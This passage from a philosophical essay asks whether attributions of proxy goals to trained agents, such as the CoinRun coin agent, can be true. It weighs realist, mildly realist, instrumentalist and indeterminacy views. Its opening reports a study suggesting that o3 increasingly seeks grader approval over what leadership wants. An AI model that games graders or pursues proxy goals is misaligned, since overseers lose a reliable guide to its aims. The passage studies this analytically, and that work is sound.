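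Højmark and colleagues' experiment is a test of this kind and has the same difficulty. The growing gap in o3 could reflect a stronger desire for approval or a change in which documents the model believed. Long training with graders might make it more plausible to a model that graders check quotation marks, and less plausible that OpenAI's executives care about them. A model that wanted only to please leadership, but doubted the documents about what leadership wanted, might still rely on the grader as its best evidence. To check for a change in belief, the researchers asked early and late versions to rate how realistic the documents were. The late version's ratings were slightly lower, by roughly the same amount for every authority, which counts against the belief explanation. But the researchers treat this result as weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it is shown may not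 match what it absorbed from such documents in training.

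## Can a proxy-goal attribution be true or false?

If two explanations of an agent's behavior keep fitting the same test results, a better test may tell them apart. Or perhaps there is nothing more to find out, and "this agent pursues the proxy" is just a convenient description. Philosophers have long argued about the same question for people's beliefs and desires, and much of what they say applies to trained agents too.

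### Four positions

Realists about inner states hold that a goal attribution is true only if the agent contains a state that represents the goal and helps to cause the agent's behaviour. Jerry Fodor held a strong version of this view about beliefs, which he thought were structures in the brain written in a "language of thought". By this standard, the claim "the coin agent seeks the right-hand side" could predict every move correctly and still be false if the network contained no such state.

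*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends what Dennett calls mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists can calculate and use even though they are not parts of an object. On this view, a goal attribution is true if it describes a real pattern in the agent's behaviour.

Instrumentalists hold that goal attributions are useful for prediction and that we should not ask whether they are also true. Dennett places the philosopher Richard Rorty near this position, reading him as holding that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. In AI research, Rajcic and Søgaard come close to instrumentalism.

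The fourth position is partial indeterminacy: some attributions are true, some are false, and some are neither because nothing about the agent settles them. Dennett holds this view together with mild realism. He takes the idea of indeterminacy from W. V. Quine, who argued that two translations of a language can disagree even though no fact determines which is correct.

### When a pattern is real

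Dennett's test for a real pattern comes from information theory. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His simplest example is a picture with ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows black bars, and random errors then change some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer.

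If a share q of the dots is wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

bits. That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 if 25% are. At 50% it is the full 900, so the rule saves nothing and there are no longer any bars to find.

A pattern can be real even when a lower-level description leaves nothing out. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule. In principle, one can build a computer out of these cells that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the rule alone would mean calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. But someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could predict the move by working out which one was best, and would often be right. Knowing every weight in a network therefore doesn't show that the network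 has no goal.

However, Dennett's test is easy to pass. "It seeks the right" describes the coin agent's route much more briefly than a list of its moves, but so does "it moves right and jumps at obstacles". Dennett accepts that two people can bet on different patterns in the same data, one simple with many errors and the other complicated with few, and both make money. Both descriptions of the coin agent may therefore pick out real patterns. To tell whether the agent has a goal rather than a reflex, we would also have to check whether the goal description compresses its behaviour more than the best description without a goal, as Orseau and colleagues do when they compare agents with devices.

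Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes a more strongly realist test. On this test, a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. This would presumably exclude an interpretation that needs a new ad hoc explanation for every surprising move.

### The argument for mere convenience

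Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. In their view, a measurement shows only how a system relates to the model that someone uses to study it, and several equally valid interpretations can coexist if each predicts successfully in its own context. One can turn this into an argument that goal attributions are never true:

1. Several goal attributions predict an agent's behaviour equally well.
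2. Nothing except predictive success could decide between them.
3. If nothing could decide between several attributions, none of them is true.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not state the third premise and might reject it, since they write that absence of measurement is not evidence of absence. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools. But without a premise of this kind, their thesis does not imply that proxy goals are only a manner of speaking.

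### Whether rival attributions predict equally well

In CoinRun's training levels, the first premise is true of the coin, the wall and the right-hand side, but it stopped being true of the wall once the agent ran through the wall. An interpretation that works only in its own context is worse than one that also works elsewhere.

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a similar case in animals. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to scan the terrain before setting out, as if planning a route. Experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction from moment to moment, according to whether it can see horizontal lines. Planning and following lines produce the same detours in ordinary surroundings, but an experimenter can tell them apart by rearranging the lines.

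A defender of the first premise can appeal to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which implies that many combinations of a goal and a planner fit everything an agent would ever do. But some of these combinations fit the agent's behaviour without helping anyone predict it. For example, "the agent wants to make exactly the moves it makes" predicts nothing unless we already know the agent's whole policy. A more serious rival is the hypothesis that the agent hates coins and reliably does the opposite of what it wants, because such an agent would make the same moves as a competent coin seeker in every level.

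Dennett quotes Donald Davidson comparing equally good interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The same air can be at 32 degrees on one scale and 0 on the other, and its temperature is still real. Perhaps the tied descriptions "seeks coins competently" and "hates coins and always acts against its wishes" also state the same fact in different ways.

This is plausible for a simple network but less so for an animal. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a theory on which desiring something typically also involves taking pleasure in seeming to have it and paying attention to information about it. An animal that hated food would differ in these ways from one that liked it, even if both always ate.

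### Whether anything else could decide

The second premise assumes that only predicting behaviour counts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts two versions of the problem of working out someone's beliefs and desires from scratch. In Davidson's version the interpreter may use only facts about behaviour, while in David Lewis's the interpreter may use every physical fact about the person. Chalmers adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter may use a network's structure, weights, activations and history. Nobody has such complete information about a brain, but researchers can have nearly all of it about a network.

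In some AI systems, this information bears quite directly on goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which use a language model to decide what to do and keep a written memory. In one example, agents in a simulated world bring about a Valentine's Day party, and the paper argues that their behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning that goal. The best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory describing that desire. An experimenter could delete the sentence and see whether the agent stopped preparing for the party, but the CoinRun network has no candidate that is so easy to find.

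Chalmers acknowledges that current methods for looking inside networks are weak at finding goals. Researchers can sometimes locate the activations behind a statement like "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", or read the state of a board game from a network's activations. These methods find states that resemble beliefs, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. The difference between beliefs and goals matters a great deal for safety, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is war.

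Internal evidence may also be too coarse to separate similar attitudes. Friedman and Duede give the example of believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A cautious walker may accept that it will rain, and take a coat, without believing it. A probe that finds what a language model treats as true could pick up either attitude. Telling them apart requires varying the evidence and the practical stakes and watching what the model does, because acceptance depends on the stakes in a way that belief does not. Friedman and Duede conclude that internal methods need to be combined with tests of behaviour in many contexts. This is a good reason not to rely on internal evidence alone, but it doesn't support the second premise, because the two kinds of evidence together may settle a question that neither could alone.

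Internal evidence can be useful even to interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. They have to consider what an agent would do in situations that nobody has tried, and its internal states can be good evidence of that. Some philosophers would still call internal evidence irrelevant, because interpretationism does not require any particular internal states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss language models in light of this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

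Rajcic and Søgaard themselves use internal evidence. They cite a study of mouse brains that found the mice encoded their progress through a task, and they infer that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. If they are right, looking inside an agent can count against the claim that it represents its goal internally. A realist about inner states would then have to call that goal attribution false, even if it predicted the agent's behavior well.

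Evidence about one agent can also come from others. Golovko (2019), in *D. Dennett and Scientific Realism*, applies to Dennett's patterns an argument by the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, who deny that a theory gets significant support only from its own predictions. Suppose researchers found that nine networks trained like the coin agent each contained a separate signal for where they were heading. That would be some evidence that a tenth had one too, although claims about the tenth made no predictions about the other nine. (It would not be conclusive, since agents with the same training can turn out differently.)

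### From undecided to untrue

The third premise rests on confusing how we find something out with what makes it true. Okasha criticises Ernest Nagel for the same mistake. The biologist Ernst Mayr had proposed that a process is goal-directed if an internal program guides it. Nagel objected that we can't observe the program, so we must be using something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha replies that Mayr could still be right about what makes a process goal-directed, even if people usually recognise such processes in another way.

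If someone deleted the coin agent's weights tomorrow, we might never learn whether it would have taken a detour to the left to get farther right, but there would still be a fact about what it would have done.

The premise is more plausible if "nothing could decide" means that all possible evidence, including evidence from inside the agent, would leave the attributions tied. Dennett thinks that ties of roughly this kind can happen. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who agree about most of what a woman believes and wants but treat different parts of her behaviour as noise. Suppose they each make 1,000 predictions. Both are right 880 times, both are wrong 20 times, and they disagree 100 times, with each right in half of those cases. Each is then right 93% of the time. If there is no pattern in which of them is right when they disagree, neither can improve by learning from the other.

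Unlike the two temperature scales, these interpretations sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown and Jones might disagree about whether Ella will take her own life, and Dennett holds that the outcome would not necessarily show whose interpretation was better. He grants that someone who examined her brain closely enough might have predicted what she did. But he thinks that person would have stopped interpreting her in terms of beliefs and desires and switched to a more detailed kind of prediction, using details that both observers had chosen to ignore. A realist about inner states can fairly reply that those details are where to look for what Ella really wanted.

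Even if Dennett is right, a tie between Brown's and Jones's attributions affects only the points on which they conflict, and both may be right about everything else. Dennett also says that some interpretations are plainly wrong. One example is an interpretation that can explain why someone handled a loaded gun only by supposing that she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, and then needs a further story to explain that mistake. The argument that goal attributions are merely convenient therefore supports, at most, the view that a few of them are neither true nor false.

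### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha asks whether goal attributions in biology state facts, reflect a human bias or serve as useful heuristics, and gives different answers in different areas. Mayr and Nagel assumed that goal-directed processes form a natural class, which includes a tadpole's development, a salmon's return to its home stream and the control of body temperature. But these processes work in very different ways, and people tend to see purposes where there are none, so we may be projecting the similarity onto them. Okasha thinks the class is real only if its members share something internal. The best candidate is a state that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about. Such a state would also explain how a salmon can head for a stream that has dried up.

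Okasha thinks that explanations of animal behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires are probably true of some species but reflect a bias when applied to others, such as the Portia spider. There may be no sharp line between really having such states and behaving as if one had them. If there is a line, behavioural experiments can't reveal it when the two cases look the same in every respect.

Evolutionary biologists also describe organisms as wanting whatever their behaviour evolved to achieve. They might say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because it wants the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha regards such a description as a valuable heuristic as long as the organism's traits all serve one overall goal, though he doesn't think the bee really wants anything. An ant infected with a liver fluke does not meet this condition. It forages as usual, but every evening it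 climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the parasite to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated the ant as one agent with one goal would misunderstand its behaviour.

A heuristic can therefore be wrong about an agent. Calling it useful to treat the agent in Keys and Chests as wanting keys implies that most of the agent's behaviour fits that goal. The agent chases the displayed keys, which fits badly with wanting keys as a means to opening chests. An instrumentalist who avoids calling the attribution "true" still has to check how well it fits the agent's behaviour.

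Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. Chalmers suggests using the word in a broad sense that does not require a mind, so that even a thermostat has the goal of reaching a certain temperature. He also thinks the same behaviour can have several good explanations. One based on a network's algorithm may predict better, while one based on goals may be easier to understand and capture generalizations that the other misses. In the broad sense of "goal", the coin agent may well have one, but we would still need to find out what it is.

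### Four statements about the coin agent

Four statements about the coin agent are easier to test than the general claim that it has a goal. For each statement, a specific observation would show it to be false.

| Statement | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| It seeks the coin | It recognises a coin in a new place, could get it at almost no cost, and passes it by |
| It seeks the wall | It could stay at the wall or return to it, but moves on |
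| It seeks the right | It is able to take a route that starts to the left and ends farther right, but never does so when that is the only way forward |
| It has a rightward reflex | It takes such a route the first time it needs one |

On present evidence, the claim "it seeks the wall" is false, because the agent passed through the permeable wall every time. The claim could still be true if the agent expected a better wall farther on, but there is no independent evidence that it did. "It seeks the coin" is harder to reject because nobody has shown that the agent recognises a coin in the middle of a level.

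The detour could show which of the last two statements is true, although a failure might only show that the network cannot find such a route.

There might still be no fact about whether the agent is trying to get to the right or has a reflex to move that way. Suppose it took very short detours but never longer ones. One could say that it is trying to get to the right but can't plan far ahead, or that it has a slightly more complicated reflex, which is to step around an obstacle and then carry on. Both descriptions might predict the same move in every level, and researchers might find nothing inside the network that estimated where a move would lead.

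A realist about inner states would then say that the agent has no goal. A mild realist could accept both descriptions as accounts of the same real pattern, and an instrumentalist would use whichever was more convenient. If goal attributions are partly indeterminate, it would be neither true nor false that the agent had a goal rather than a reflex. This last view seems the most reasonable if we use "goal" in its ordinary, fairly loose sense, which doesn't specify how long a detour must be to count as evidence of a goal. That indeterminacy would be no reason to doubt that "it seeks the wall" is false.

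### What reliance alone allows a researcher to say

Suppose a researcher has shown only that moving the coin hardly affects the agent's route, while changing some feature of the right-hand side does affect it. Under any of the four positions, the researcher can say that the agent relies on that feature, because the experiment measured that reliance.

A realist about inner states should conclude nothing further from the result, since an agent could rely on the feature as a cue, as part of a goal or as the trigger of a reflex. The result still helps researchers decide what to look for inside the network.

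A mild realist may also say that the agent's tendency to move right is a real pattern in its behaviour, if "it moves right" is a short description that predicts what the agent does in new levels. To call the pattern a goal, the realist also has to compare the goal description with descriptions that don't mention goals.

An instrumentalist may say that it is useful to treat the agent as trying to go right in levels like those tested, if doing so has helped predict its moves. But that gives little support to a warning that a more capable version would pursue this goal more effectively, because the warning assumes that the description will still work after the agent changes, which the experiment did not test.

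Someone who accepts partial indeterminacy may leave open whether the agent has a goal or a reflex, but should not yet say that there is no fact of the matter. That claim would require evidence that the two descriptions still fit the agent's behaviour equally well under further tests, including the detour, and that nothing inside the network supports one description over the other.
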